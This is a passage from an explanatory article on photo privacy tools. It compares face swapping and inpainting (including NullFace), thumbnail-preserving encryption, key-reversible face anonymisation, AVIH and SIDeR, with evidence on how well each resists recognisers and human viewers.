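People may prefer one edit to another without being willing to post it. If the woman was quietly enjoying her coffee, an edit that makes her look surprised would suggest to her friends that something had just happened. Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, and they may well ask her about it. The participants in *Imago Obscura* who refused edits that changed the moment would probably also object to an invented mood.

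Makeup changes the meaning of the moment less, but it changes how a person presents herself. Somebody who already wears lipstick might accept a different shade, but somebody who never wears makeup, perhaps for religious reasons, might prefer a few spots of noise. Both kinds of edit seem best suited to posed portraits, provided the person can choose from several versions. Like cloaks, these edits may still fail against a later recogniser.

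### Swapping, generating and removing

Hiding someone from human viewers requires a bigger change. *Face swapping* puts another face, real or artificial, on the person's head and tries to keep the original expression and gaze direction. A second approach erases the face and has a generative model fill the hole with a new one, a step called *inpainting*. Inpainting can also replace the whole person with background.

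*Privacy Intelligence* (2020), a survey of photo privacy on social networks, describes a tool that removes pedestrians and vehicles from street imagery in this way. Removal is the safest of the three for the man because it takes away his coat and build as well as his face. The program also has to remove his shadow and his reflection in the café window. Removing him would also leave an empty table in the photo, which the woman did not want.

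An invented number on the number plate might belong to a real car, a risk which plain paint avoids. Illegible characters would avoid this too and still look natural from a distance.

### How NullFace makes a new face

Inpainting erases the expression, the gaze and the angle of the head along with the identity. Some tools measure these beforehand by marking points on the face, but the marks can be unreliable. *NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) avoids erasing the face and uses an existing diffusion model without further training.

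The program first makes a series of increasingly noisy versions of the photo, x₁ to x_T. It then works out which noise the model would have needed at each step to get back from one version to the previous one:

z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t(x_t, c)) / σ_t

Here μ_t is the model's prediction of the cleaner picture, c is the text prompt, and σ_t is the amount of randomness at that step. With all the z_t, which record the pose, lighting and background in detail, the model can reproduce the photo almost perfectly.

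Next, a face recogniser computes the man's embedding, and the program multiplies it by −λ, where λ is a positive number. The result points away from his identity. A larger λ makes the new face less like his.

The program then rebuilds the picture from the noise. At each step it asks the model for two predictions, one guided by the reversed embedding (c_id) and one without any identity (∅), and combines them:

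ε̂ = s · ε(x_t, c_id) + (1 − s) · ε(x_t, ∅)

In the main tests, s was 10. The formula then takes the prediction without an identity and adds ten times the difference that the reversed embedding makes. Setting s to 20 changed the identity even more, but the faces looked less real.

Kung and colleagues apply the reversed embedding only in the later steps. In a 100-step process, they skip the first 70, when the model sets the overall layout. Skipping fewer steps hides the identity better but changes the pose more. The user can also mark parts of the face to leave unchanged. For example, a dermatologist could keep the acne on a patient's cheeks and change the rest of the face.

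Kung and colleagues also built an inpainting version for comparison. It hid identity slightly better than NullFace, but its error in the angle of the head was about twice as large (0.127 compared with 0.058 on one collection of photos), and it preserved expression and gaze less well. NullFace is therefore more attractive for studies of behaviour. For the man in the café photo, whose exact gaze doesn't matter, plain inpainting may be the better choice.

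### What can still identify the person

In its designers' own tests, NullFace did very well against face recognisers while leaving the eyes and mouth visible. The recogniser AdaFace correctly matched the new faces to the originals for only about 10 of 4,852 people (0.21 percent) in one collection and 16 of 4,722 (0.34 percent) in another.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) retested NullFace in *Beyond Inference Intervention* to compare it with their own tool. AdaFace ranked the right person first for 1.1 percent of the new faces in one collection and 2.3 percent in the other, about five to seven times the rates NullFace's designers reported. It ranked the right person in the top five for 3.2 and 4.5 percent. The exact figures are doubtful because Yang and colleagues used different selections of photos, and their results table gives two other tools identical scores to four decimals in several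 places, which looks like a copying error. Still, the designers' figures may well be too optimistic.

Match rates from different papers are hard to compare. Salar, Liu and Zhao (2025), in *Controllable Localized Face Anonymization via Diffusion Inpainting*, report that the recogniser FaceNet re-identified 13.8 percent of people in a selection from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photos, after an older tool, FAMS, had anonymised their faces. Kung and colleagues report 0.9 percent for the same tool and recogniser on a larger selection from the same collection. Probably one team counted every pair of faces above a certain similarity and the other counted correct search results.

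Keeping parts of the real face makes recognition much easier. Salar, Liu and Zhao measured this for men in the same collection:

| Part of the face left unchanged | Share re-identified |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.5% |
| Lips | 2.1% |
| Eyes | 3.7% |
| Eyebrows | 9.0% |
| Nose | 9.7% |
| Eyes, nose and lips | 24.2% |

Kung and colleagues also found the nose surprisingly revealing. Leaving it visible reduced privacy more than leaving both the eyes and the mouth visible, and in the worst combinations AdaFace matched about 30 percent of the faces. When a doctor publishes a picture of a patient's nose, changing the rest of the face may therefore not be enough to protect the patient's identity.

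Someone could also try to connect several protected photos of the same man with each other. NullFace always reverses his embedding, so his new faces may resemble one another. Yang and colleagues choose a random identity each time instead, at a right angle to the original. If v is the code for the man's identity and r is a random one, the new code is

u = r − (r·v / ‖v‖²) v

The subtraction removes any part of r that points towards or away from v. In a test with 200 new faces for each of eight people, the faces varied widely and mixed with those made for the other people, whereas earlier tools produced less varied faces. This variety is useful for separate photos, but in a video the same person needs the same new face in every frame.

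If a tool is predictable, an adversary who suspects a few particular people could run their photos through it and compare the results with the edited picture, as with pixelation. Kung and colleagues tested a simpler attack, applying the reversal a second time. It raised the match rate only from 0.08 to 0.31 percent, but this result does not rule out the comparison attack.

All these figures come from software comparing faces, so they don't measure how often a sister or colleague would recognise the man. An acquaintance can also recognise him by his hair, coat and build, which a face replacement is not meant to change. His expression, which NullFace is designed to preserve, might also identify him if he has a characteristic grin, especially in video.

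*Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos* (Wöhler, Ikehata and Aizawa, 2024) describes an earlier study in which participants mostly failed to identify public figures whose faces had been swapped. The participants had not been told about the swaps. They might do better after a warning, because a viewer who believes that a face is real has little reason to look for other clues. Relatives might also do better, since they know the person more closely than viewers know a public figure. Until someone tests replaced faces on real acquaintances, it is safer to assume that the man's sister will recognize him unless the edit also changes his clothes and build.

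### What viewers think of replaced content

Wöhler and colleagues studied 360-degree videos, which are nearly impossible to film without capturing bystanders. They recorded 16 street and park scenes in Japan and made three protected versions of each, with black boxes, blur or swapped faces. Everyone in the swapped version got the same artificial face. Twenty people in the United States watched on ordinary screens and twenty in Japan wore headsets. After each video, they said whether it had been altered and how.

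| Version | Correct answers, screen | Correct answers, headset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black boxes | 91% | 96% |
| Blur | 86% | 85% |
| Swapped faces | 33% | 43% |
| Unaltered | 59% | 88% |

The participants knew all three methods in advance and still missed most of the face swaps. Eight people in the screen group and four in the headset group spotted none. Hardly anyone noticed that all the passers-by had the same face, though one person who did found it scary. The screen group also suspected many unaltered videos, so knowing about face swaps may have made them distrust real faces.

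In interviews afterwards, the headset group called face swapping natural 11 times. But six of the 20 wondered whether it protected people enough, since they often could not tell whether a face had been swapped. When asked which method such videos should use, 12 chose blur, six chose face swapping, and two said either would do. Both groups rated face swapping as less effective than the visible methods.

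These ratings measure how safe each method seemed to viewers, because nobody in the study tried to identify the people in the videos. The viewers' reasoning is understandable but unreliable. They trusted blur because they could see it, although blur is often weak, and they doubted the swaps because the swaps were convincing. A bystander who sees himself in a swapped video would know that the face is not his own, but other viewers have no way to check.

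The swaps' one visible weakness was that the picture flickered when the detector briefly missed a face. This is also a privacy problem, because the video showed the real face during the flicker and anyone could pause it there.

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Human Perception of Generative Content Replacement (GCR) in Image Privacy Protection*, tested replacement on a much wider range of content. They edited each of 270 photos, which contained 23 kinds of private content, in five ways: blurring the content, applying a cartoon effect, covering it with a solid colour, removing it, and replacing it with something similar made by a generative model. Online participants each judged ten of the resulting 1,350 pictures. Participants could not detect the edit in 60 percent of the pictures with replaced content, and they rated this method highest for visual harmony and overall satisfaction.

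The tool turned the text on a ticket into illegible letters and a private house into a different building, according to a University of Tokyo press release (2024). It had trouble with hands and faces, as many generators did at the time. (In one place, the press release says that 60 percent of viewers were fooled, but the researchers' figure refers to pictures.)

The evidence that replacing content protects privacy is weaker than the evidence that it keeps pictures looking natural. Xu, Fang and colleagues say only that replacement did "reasonably well" at keeping people from identifying the original content. A similar-looking substitute can also reveal what kind of thing it replaced. For example, a fake boarding pass still shows that the person was about to fly.

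### When a believable picture is false

A photo with an invented face shows a person who was not there, and viewers are less likely to realize this if the fake is good. Wöhler and colleagues point out that somebody could abuse this by putting a real person's face on a pedestrian in a red-light district or by filling a tourism video with attractive faces. They also note that an editor could unintentionally erase an ethnic group from a street scene by using the same artificial face for everyone.

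How much such a change matters depends on what people use the picture for. The woman's friends look at the café photo to see her and the place, so a made-up stranger at the next table hardly matters to them. One participant in *Imago Obscura* replaced a roof and was satisfied because the picture didn't look bad. The change would matter if somebody later used the photo as evidence of who had been at the café, so she should keep the original somewhere private.

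In research data, a replacement is acceptable if it preserves what the researchers want to measure. Wöhler and colleagues describe a study that swapped children's faces in videos used to study and diagnose autism. The swaps did not reproduce the children's gaze exactly, but the researchers considered them a worthwhile compromise where privacy has to be strict. Gaze errors can corrupt a study of eye contact, though they don't matter for counting the children in a room. Anyone who publishes such data should therefore name the tool and report its errors. Wöhler and colleagues also note that medical and criminal data may need protection that others can verify, which is easier with a visible filter.

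Realistic replacement is hardest to defend in news photographs, because readers treat them as records of an event and news organisations generally forbid photographers to add or remove content. Putting a natural-looking fake face in a picture of a protest breaks that rule even if the editor means well, and it gives people who dispute the event a reason to doubt the rest of the picture. A solid mask is ugly, but it doesn't mislead readers about who was there.

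Replacement is easier to justify in documentary film, where viewers may spend an hour with a witness who would be in danger if recognised. A black box over the face would hide the witness's expressions of emotion. In *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), David France replaced the faces of people fleeing anti-gay persecution with those of volunteers, and told viewers so at the start. The volunteers had agreed to this, unlike a bystander whose face is taken from the web. Drawing over the face in an artistic style is a more obvious alternative, but it may not preserve the emotion. In a study that Wöhler and colleagues describe, viewers responded to stylised interviews much as they did to interviews with common filters, and differently from how they responded to unaltered ones.

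Disclosure solves most of the honesty problem in all four settings, but it can weaken the protection. Once viewers know about the swaps, they may start using coats and tattoos to identify people. A general notice, such as "we have replaced the faces of bystanders", reduces this risk because it doesn't single anyone out. Protection that depends on nobody suspecting a swap is unreliable anyway, since any viewer might guess.

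A notice that the face is artificial also protects people outside the picture. The man's new face may resemble a real person, and a face search could return that person's name. Someone who has seen the notice has a reason to ignore the match. A small mark in the corner of the picture is more likely than a caption to stay with the photo when somebody copies it.

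## Giving trusted viewers a key to the original

Replacing a face in a photo with an invented one hides the person from friends as well as strangers, because they all see the same picture. With a secret key, everyone still gets the same protected file, but trusted viewers can use the key to turn it back into the original. The key is usually a long random number. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to try even for someone who knows exactly how the method works.

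If the woman in the café photo wants only ten friends to see the original, she can send it to them privately. A key is more useful when the picture has to be stored on somebody else's server, or when nobody knows yet who will need the original, as with security footage that the police may want after a crime.

### Browsing encrypted photos

Suppose the woman keeps the untouched café photo in a cloud album with thousands of others. If she encrypts them all with ordinary encryption, both she and an intruder will see only static when they scroll through the album. Putting a normal thumbnail inside each encrypted file doesn't help, because Google Drive, Dropbox and iCloud ignore it, as Tajik, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2019) found in *Balancing Image Privacy and Usability with Thumbnail-Preserving Encryption*.

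Thumbnail-preserving encryption turns a picture into one that looks like coloured noise at full size. When the service shrinks it, the noise averages out and the thumbnail of the original appears. *Thumbnail Preserving Encryption for JPEG* (Wright and Feng, 2015) proposed the idea. According to Zhao and colleagues, the first scheme only shuffled the content, and cryptographers have shown that shuffling alone is not secure. *Approximate Thumbnail Preserving Encryption* (Marohn, Wright and colleagues, 2017) offered three schemes whose thumbnails are similar to the original ones but not identical. The 2019 scheme preserves the thumbnail exactly and restores every pixel.

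It divides the picture into square blocks and scrambles each one without changing its sum. Take a tiny block with the grey values 10, 20, 30 and 40. They add up to 100, so the average, which becomes one pixel of the thumbnail, is 25. The number of ordered sets of four values with the same sum is

(103 × 102 × 101) / 6 = 176,851

Someone who sees only the encrypted block can't tell which of these was the original. Shuffling alone would allow only 24 orders and would reveal the four values.

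The program first splits the block into the pairs (10, 20) and (30, 40). Exactly 31 pairs add up to 30, from (0, 30) to (30, 0). The program uses the key to generate a number, say 17, and moves 17 places along this list to (27, 3). It does the same with the 71 pairs that add up to 70, starting again from the top when it reaches the end, so a move of 53 places turns (30, 40) into (12, 58). Then it shuffles all four values, perhaps to (12, 27, 58, 3), which gives it new pairs for the next round. The four values still add up to 100. After many rounds the values are thoroughly mixed, and the owner can undo every step with the key.

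The generated numbers also depend on something unique to the file, such as its name or date, so that identical blocks in two photos come out differently. The security proof assumes that the owner never reuses a name or date.

### How many rounds are enough

Tajik and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, nobody without the key can distinguish the encrypted picture from a randomly chosen picture with the same thumbnail. They could not calculate how many rounds that takes for blocks of a practical size. Their upper limit is

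2 · [log(1/ε) + log(N − 1)] / log(1/λ)

where ε is the permitted distance from perfect randomness, N is the number of possible blocks with the same sum, and λ measures how slowly the values mix, with 1 the slowest. They could compute λ only for 363 very small cases, where it never exceeded 0.54.

If λ is about 0.5 for large blocks too, they expect a block of 32 by 32 pixels to need at most about 1,024 rounds. But their own formula seems to give a limit of about 16,500, since N can be as large as 2⁸¹⁸⁰ for such a block and they set ε to 2⁻⁸⁰. Fewer rounds may well be enough, but the paper doesn't show that 1,024 are. Their browser plug-in took about 280 seconds to encrypt a one-megapixel picture with 1,000 rounds, so 16,500 would take more than an hour.

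The scheme also requires exact pixel values, which JPEG compression changes, so a service that recompresses uploads could make the original unrecoverable. In a lossless format, the encrypted files were up to 73 percent larger than the originals because noise is hard to compress. *IoT Privacy Protection* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a JPEG version with less file growth and lossless decryption.

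### Choosing the block size

Larger blocks hide more from everyone, including the owner. The table shows what remains of a photo 1,000 pixels wide that contains a face 200 pixels wide.

| Block size | Width of thumbnail | Blocks across the face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | 200 pixels | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 pixels | 20 |
| 20 × 20 | 50 pixels | 10 |
| 50 × 50 | 20 pixels | 4 |

Tajik and colleagues tested whether owners can work with such thumbnails, using scenes from the television series *Friends* in place of people's own photos. They shrank each of 80 pictures until Google's image recognition service could no longer recognise anything useful in it, which left thumbnails 42 to 64 pixels wide. Then 200 people who knew the series worked with the thumbnails, and 100 others worked with the originals.

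| Task | Score with thumbnails | Score with originals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching pictures to descriptions | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Finding the picture that fits a description | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Naming the character in a portrait | 0.78 | 0.87 |

A perfect score is 1. People were also slower with thumbnails in most tasks. Matching ten pictures from different settings took 156 seconds on average, compared with 120 for the originals. That seems acceptable for finding a holiday photo, and people probably remember pictures they took themselves better than scenes from a series.

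The evidence for privacy is weaker. Fans could name most of the characters, so the man's sister could probably name him in a thumbnail of the same quality. Tajik and colleagues accept that close relatives may recognise people, and that celebrities may be recognisable too. They also tested only one recognition service, which had no special training on tiny pictures. A thumbnail contains the same information as a pixelated photo, which a specially trained network may still recognise. McPherson and colleagues therefore advise designers to measure what the best recognition software can extract, rather than rely on people's failure to recognise anything.

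The method therefore works best for photos in which only the fine details are private. With 20-pixel blocks, a thumbnail of the café photo would show a parked car but not its plate number. If the woman wants to hide that the man was there at all, she needs blocks so large that she might no longer be able to find the photo herself.

### Faces that a key can restore

Noise would ruin a photo meant for friends, though it is fine in a private album. Reversible anonymisation instead shows the public a believable invented face and lets the key holder recover the real one. Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025), in *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, do this with an existing diffusion model and a 128-bit key.

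The program runs the model without randomness for 50 steps to turn the photo into 12,288 numbers that look like noise. The key determines a plus or minus sign for each number in the area of the face. Suppose four of the numbers are 0.8, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their signs are −, +, − and +. Multiplying each number by its sign gives −0.8, −1.2, −0.3 and 0.5. In this kind of noise 0.8 and −0.8 are equally likely, so the new numbers are as plausible as the old ones, and the model can turn them into a realistic face. To restore the original, the program converts the new face back into noise and multiplies by the same signs again, which cancels the first change.

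Labarbarie and colleagues tested this on pairs of photos of the same person. They changed one photo in each pair and checked whether recognisers still matched it to the other. They set the match threshold so that recognisers would wrongly match at most 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people.

| Recogniser | Untouched photo | Invented face | Restored with the right key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet | 91.0% | 0.3% | 38.8% |
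| ArcFace | 99.1% | 0.6% | 70.5% |
| AdaFace | 99.6% | 0.5% | 70.2% |

Protection against these recognisers was excellent, but ArcFace failed to match about three in ten restored faces, despite the claim of "exact identity recovery" in the paper's summary. Flipping signs is perfectly reversible, but the diffusion process can be reversed only approximately, and the program has to find the outline of the face again in the altered picture. This is a serious weakness for security footage, because the police could get a sharp, believable face that does not look enough like the suspect. It is safer to publish the invented face and keep the original in an ordinary encrypted file.

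An older tool, G2Face, restored faces well enough for ArcFace to match 76 percent of them. But it hides the original inside the new face without a key, so anyone with the software can recover it.

With the new method, a key with one wrong bit never recovered the original face, and instead produced either a different face or a badly damaged picture. Labarbarie and colleagues argue that an attacker therefore can't tell whether a key was right. This is plausible when a different face appears, but a badly damaged picture shows that the key was wrong.

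### Attackers who go around the key

A serious attacker would train software to undo the protection rather than guess keys. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such restoration attacks on cloaks in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*. After the attacks, Fawkes protected only 10 to 23 percent of photos, depending on the attack, and a newer tool, Chameleon, protected 22 to 70 percent.

Their own tool, ARFP, makes the cloak depend on a 256-bit key. It also trains the cloaking network against a simulated attacker, alternating between teaching the attacker to restore the photos and teaching the network to make this harder. ARFP still protected 87 to 93 percent of photos after the same attacks. Under one attack, removing the key lowered protection from 91 to 41 percent, and removing the simulated attacker lowered it to 25 percent. An attack unlike those tested might be more effective.

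The evidence that the right key restores the photo is weak. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured similarity to the original in decibels and with SSIM, where higher scores mean a closer match. The restored photos scored 31.2 dB, a typical error of about 7 brightness steps per pixel, and 0.94 on SSIM. The cloaked photos had the same two scores before restoration. This may be a copying error, but if the numbers are right, the key brought the photos no closer to the originals on either measure.

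With one wrong bit in the key, the restoration scores fell to 14.3 dB and 0.38. A poor restoration doesn't protect the person, because an attacker without the key can keep the cloaked photo, which is a much better picture. The person is protected because recognisers still fail after an attack.

Labarbarie and colleagues did not test their invented faces against this kind of attacker, so the tiny match rates in the table apply only to an attacker who uses the new face as it is.

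### When a key leaks or disappears

Anyone who has saved the protected file can restore it once they have the key. The woman can choose a new key for later photos, but the old key still restores copies that people already have. She can't take a key back from a former friend, and a friend who has restored the photo can forward it to anybody.

Using a separate key for each photo limits the damage from a leak. This matters especially for the sign-flipping method, where photos that share a key also share a pattern of signs. Someone who has both the original and the protected version of one photo could convert them to noise, compare the signs, and try the recovered pattern on another photo. Conversion errors would make some of the signs wrong, and nobody seems to have tested this attack, but there is no reason to take the risk of sharing keys.

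Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that if the key is lost, nobody can recover the original from the protected photo. They deliberately left out any back door. The woman should therefore keep a backup of each key, away from the account that holds the pictures.

For the man at the next table in the café photo, an irreversible change is best. Nobody who looks at the photo needs to see his real face, and if the change were reversible, somebody might later recover it. Reversibility is worth this risk when someone may need the original, as when a doctor has to examine a patient's face again.

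### Pictures that only a program needs to read

Sometimes no person has to look at a picture. For example, the face-recognition system on an office door compares each visitor with stored photos of employees, often kept on a cloud server. *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents AVIH, a method that turns such photos into noise that the recogniser still matches to the right people.

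Unlike a cloak, AVIH is designed to change the picture completely but preserve its embedding. This is possible because networks also accept images that mean nothing to people.

The owner first trains a *key model* G, a network that learns to reproduce whatever face it receives. AVIH then starts from random noise and adjusts it, step by step, to find a protected picture x′ that solves

minimise over x′: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + λ · V(x′) + μ · ‖x − G(x′)‖²

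Here x is the original photo and f(x) is its embedding. The first term keeps the protected picture recognisable to the chosen program. The last term ensures that the key model turns the noise back into the photo. Su and colleagues report that other models, even those of the same design, restore the photo poorly.

V removes the outlines that would otherwise remain visible. The program divides the picture into overlapping blocks, adds up the pixel values in each, and measures separately for red, green and blue how much these sums vary. In a portrait against a dark wall, the blocks on the face have much higher sums than those on the wall. Making the sums nearly equal hides the shape of the head.

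The pictures an office door's face recognition system stores hardly need to look natural, because nobody browses them the way friends look at cloaked photos. They can look like static, which gives the program far more freedom to change pixels and can't mislead anyone about who was where. If somebody has to check a disputed match, the owner can use the key model to recover the original.

Some systems don't need an original either. Zhao and colleagues describe a lensless camera that records only patterns people can't interpret. A trained network uses these patterns to recognise what somebody is doing. However, such programs usually need training on the protected pictures and can do only fairly coarse tasks.

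### Does SIDeR fit?

*SIDeR* (Bao, Du and colleagues, February 2026) appears to improve on AVIH. It uses a diffusion model to create a natural face that is meant to look like someone else but has nearly the same embedding as the real one. It also hides the original photo inside the new picture, and a password restores it. In the paper's tests, the restored photos scored 39 to 40 dB, compared with 27 to 28 dB for AVIH. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 3 and 11 brightness steps, respectively. A wrong password produces a decoy, another invented face that recognisers also match to the real person.

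SIDeR does not restrict recognition to an authorised program, though. Bao and colleagues designed it to work on recognisers it had not seen, and on average it succeeded about 97 percent of the time on four of them. Two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, also gave its pictures high similarity scores. A face search engine might therefore identify the woman from a SIDeR picture, which is exactly what she wants to prevent. (The comparison with makeup tools, which scored lower, is probably unfair, because those tools try to match a different person and SIDeR only has to preserve the existing match.)

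Bao and colleagues also did not test whether people can recognise the new faces. They object that people can see the noise in pictures made by methods like AVIH. That is true, and a thief who sees it might realise there is something to restore. This seems a minor drawback for an office gallery, and AVIH's pictures are at least meant for only one recogniser. Su and colleagues report that other recognisers can't identify them.

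### What an intruder can still reconstruct

AVIH's weak point is the size of its key, which is a whole neural network. Storing a key model for every photo takes a lot of space, so Su and colleagues normally used a single one for an entire collection. Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unveiling Hidden Visual Information* that this reuse lets an attacker recover the photos without the key.

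Their attacker has stolen the protected gallery and the recogniser, which are on the same server. He trains a replica of the key model and requires each restored picture to have the same embedding as its protected version. This requirement alone produces noisy pictures that have the right embeddings but don't look like the originals. Jang and colleagues therefore also flip and crop the restored pictures at random before checking the embedding, and train the replica to produce pictures that look like real photos. The reconstructions improve as more photos share a key model. The attack worked on faces, pedestrians and vehicles.

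Even with a perfect key, an intruder who can run the recogniser could learn who works in the office without restoring any pictures. AVIH hides what people look like from anyone who opens the files, but each protected picture has nearly the same embedding as the real face, so the intruder can compare it with named photos from the web.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read, would protect the gallery much better, but Jang and colleagues consider it far too slow for large networks. Until it is fast enough, operators who use AVIH should give each photo its own key model where storage allows, and guard the recogniser as carefully as the keys.

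## Testing a protected picture on people and on machines

Published protection rates don't reliably predict how well a tool will protect a particular photo, partly because researchers measure success in so many ways. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of 112 methods for hiding faces, found 69 different measures, 60 of which were each used for fewer than one in ten methods. Researchers reported tests on people for only about 15 percent of the methods. The woman in the café photo should therefore test her own picture before she posts it.

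A tester needs three separate results: what the adversary can still learn, what the intended viewer has lost, and what has changed outside the private content. A combined score can hide a failure, because a badly damaged picture scores well on keeping information from the adversary. In *Facial Identity Anonymization via Intrinsic and Extrinsic Attention Distraction* (2024), about 30 people tried to recognise anonymised faces. An older tool, CIAGAN, hid identity best, which the paper attributes to its faces being too distorted to recognise.

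The third result is easiest to get for the number plate and the man at the next table. The woman can subtract the original from the edited file and check the areas she didn't mark. With plain paint, the difference there should be zero, apart from compression. An editor that regenerates the whole picture may also have redrawn a shop sign or another guest's face. A cloak has no marked area, so she would have to check whether other software still gives the same output for the photo, such as her estimated age or expression.

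### Searching for the person

A machine test should start with the unprotected photo. If the recogniser can't find the woman in that photo, its failure on the cloaked version doesn't show that the cloaking worked.

Researchers testing verification (comparing two photos) commonly set the threshold so that the recogniser wrongly accepts 0.1 or 0.01 percent of pairs of different people, according to *Face De-Identification*. They then count how many pairs of the same person it still accepts. The woman, however, needs to test a search of a whole gallery of stored faces.

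NIST (2019), the US standards agency that tests face recognisers, describes a gallery search by the number of people in the gallery (N), the number of candidates somebody examines (R) and the similarity threshold (T). In what NIST calls investigation, T is zero and the search always returns a list for a person to look through. In what it calls identification, T is higher and the search returns only sufficiently similar faces. The false negative identification rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them. NIST treats this as an error rate, and it is also the woman's protection rate.

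According to NIST, most search software compares the new photo with every stored face and sorts the scores. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, searching a gallery of 12 million faces would produce about 12,000 wrong matches, so a threshold that works for verification is far too loose for a large search. Test results at one threshold are a poor guide to results at another.

Suppose the woman's stored photo comes third in a search, with a similarity of 0.41, and the match threshold is 0.50. Her cloak passes a top-one test, fails a top-five test without a threshold, and passes any test that applies the threshold. All three results are correct, so she should record the rank and the score instead of just "protected".

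The rank matters more if a person reviews the list. NIST reports that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often comes first but with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones, so a human has to decide. If a cloak lowers the score but not the rank, the decision may go to a reviewer who can easily see that both pictures show the same person.

Her test gallery should contain several ordinary photos of her, because a real gallery probably does, and each photo is another chance of a match. A few thousand strangers are enough for a first test. A larger gallery would contain more lookalikes who could rank above her, so a small gallery is, if anything, a stricter test of the cloak.

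She should test with recognisers that were not used to compute the cloak, preferably several with different designs. She should also test the copy that other people will get, by posting the photo to a restricted audience, downloading it and searching with that file. If she runs free recognisers on her own computer, she can do the search without giving a company more pictures of her face.

### Grading the evidence

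Zhang and colleagues, in their August 2026 survey of protective perturbations, propose three axes for judging such results:

| Axis | Weak evidence | Better | Strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transferability | The protector had the target model itself (white-box) | The protector knew some of its parts (gray-box) | The protector had only surrogates (black-box) |
| Adaptability | The protection worked in a fixed test | It survived routine processing, such as compression | It survived someone who knew about it and tried to defeat it |
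| Deployment readiness | It worked on the designers' own models | It worked on outside systems or human users | It has worked in sustained everyday use |

In research on attacks, white-box access to the target model is the worst case to defend against. For picture protection, needing that access is a weakness, because the protector will rarely have it.

By these definitions, LowKey has black-box evidence from outside systems, because its cloaks worked on Amazon's and Microsoft's services. The cloaks also worked after blurring, but failed against a recogniser adapted to them. FaceCloak has black-box evidence and still worked after routine processing, but it was tested only in the laboratory. The woman's home test would earn the same grades as FaceCloak's if she used unseen recognisers and the downloaded copy.

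The survey's table of privacy filters has an adaptability column, which records whether a tool adjusts to the picture or allows recovery of the original, and a readiness column, which records where the tool runs. Neither column covers what the protection withstood or who tested it, so a reader who wants to grade a tool on either point has to go back to the original tests.

### One picture or fifty

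A protection rate of 95 percent per picture sounds high. But if the woman posts 50 cloaked photos and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 50 are protected is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percent. On average, two or three of her photos would fail, and one may be enough to connect her name with the account. For a 95 percent chance that all 50 hold, each photo would need a protection rate of about 99.9 percent.

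Outcomes for different photos of the same person are probably not independent. At one extreme, a tool with an average protection rate of 95 percent could protect 95 percent of its users in every photo and the other 5 percent in none.

Results can vary widely from person to person. *A comparative study between state‐of‐the‐art MRI deidentification and AnonyMI* tested ways of hiding faces in medical head scans. In one experiment, viewers identified the right person in 36 percent of trials on average, but the figure for individual people ranged from 12 to 49 percent. The woman should therefore give more weight to results on her own face than to an average over strangers.

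### Four questions for people

Studies of human viewers ask at least four different questions, and a good answer to one doesn't imply a good answer to another.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a test in which 330 people looked at 50 bird photos each and judged whether each one had been perturbed. The photos came in sets of five, one untouched and four with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness steps. Someone who always answered "perturbed" would be right 80 percent of the time, so a tester has to report separately how often people suspect untouched pictures.

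To check whether a protected picture looks natural, testers should show it to viewers among ordinary photos, without the original, and should not mention editing until the viewers have answered.

The *Face-Off* studies asked participants whether they would share cloaked pictures. Their answers measure acceptance, and people can accept a protection they know to be weak. In the focus groups for *Publishing Identifiable Patient Photographs in the Digital Age*, participants said that a black bar across the face would make them more comfortable, but acknowledged that it would not make them anonymous.

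The only way to test protection against people is to ask them to identify the person in the picture, and the result depends on how the tester asks. In *Learning to Anonymize Faces for Privacy Preserving Action Detection* (2018), ten people looked at altered faces. When they had to say whether two of the faces showed the same person, they were right 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But they could still name 19.75 percent of the celebrities they knew. Even so, eight of the ten said they would feel protected by the technology.

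### The Forbes matching test

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Forbes*, tested identification with a multiple-choice task. Their tool hides a face from people but leaves it recognisable to software, the opposite of a cloak. It divides the face into 7 by 7 blocks, averages and warps them, and adds patterns and colour changes. It then adjusts the settings to keep the embedding close to that of the original.

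Fifteen volunteers each saw 30 obscured faces per method. For each face, they chose among five ordinary photos, one of which showed the same person in a different pose and against a different background. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. If some viewers really recognise the person and the rest guess, the share who recognise the person is

k = (p − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)

where p is the share of correct answers. The third column of the table gives k. The last column shows how often the recogniser AdaFace correctly judged whether two photos showed the same person, where guessing would give 50 percent and unaltered photos gave 99.8 percent.

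| Method | Correct answers by people | After allowing for guessing | Correct answers by software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | 83.8% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Pixelation | 76.2% | 70% | 85.6% |
| FALCO, which generates a new face | 68.4% | 61% | 78.7% |
| Forbes, version tuned to the task | 24.2% | 5% | 98.7% |

Kim and colleagues fairly describe their result as close to guessing, but 109 of the 450 answers (24.2 percent) were correct, compared with an average of 90 expected from guessing. If the answers were independent, guessing would produce at least 109 correct answers less than 2 percent of the time. A few of the 30 faces may have been fairly easy to recognise, and the average doesn't show which ones.

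The result for FALCO suggests that replacing a face may not hide who the person is. Its faces are invented, but they keep attributes such as age and hair colour, which seem to have been enough to pick the right person out of five. *PerFace* (2025) also warns that people may believe a swapped face is the same person when a recogniser assigns it a different identity. Forbes would be a bad choice for hiding the man at the next table, because face search software could probably still find him.

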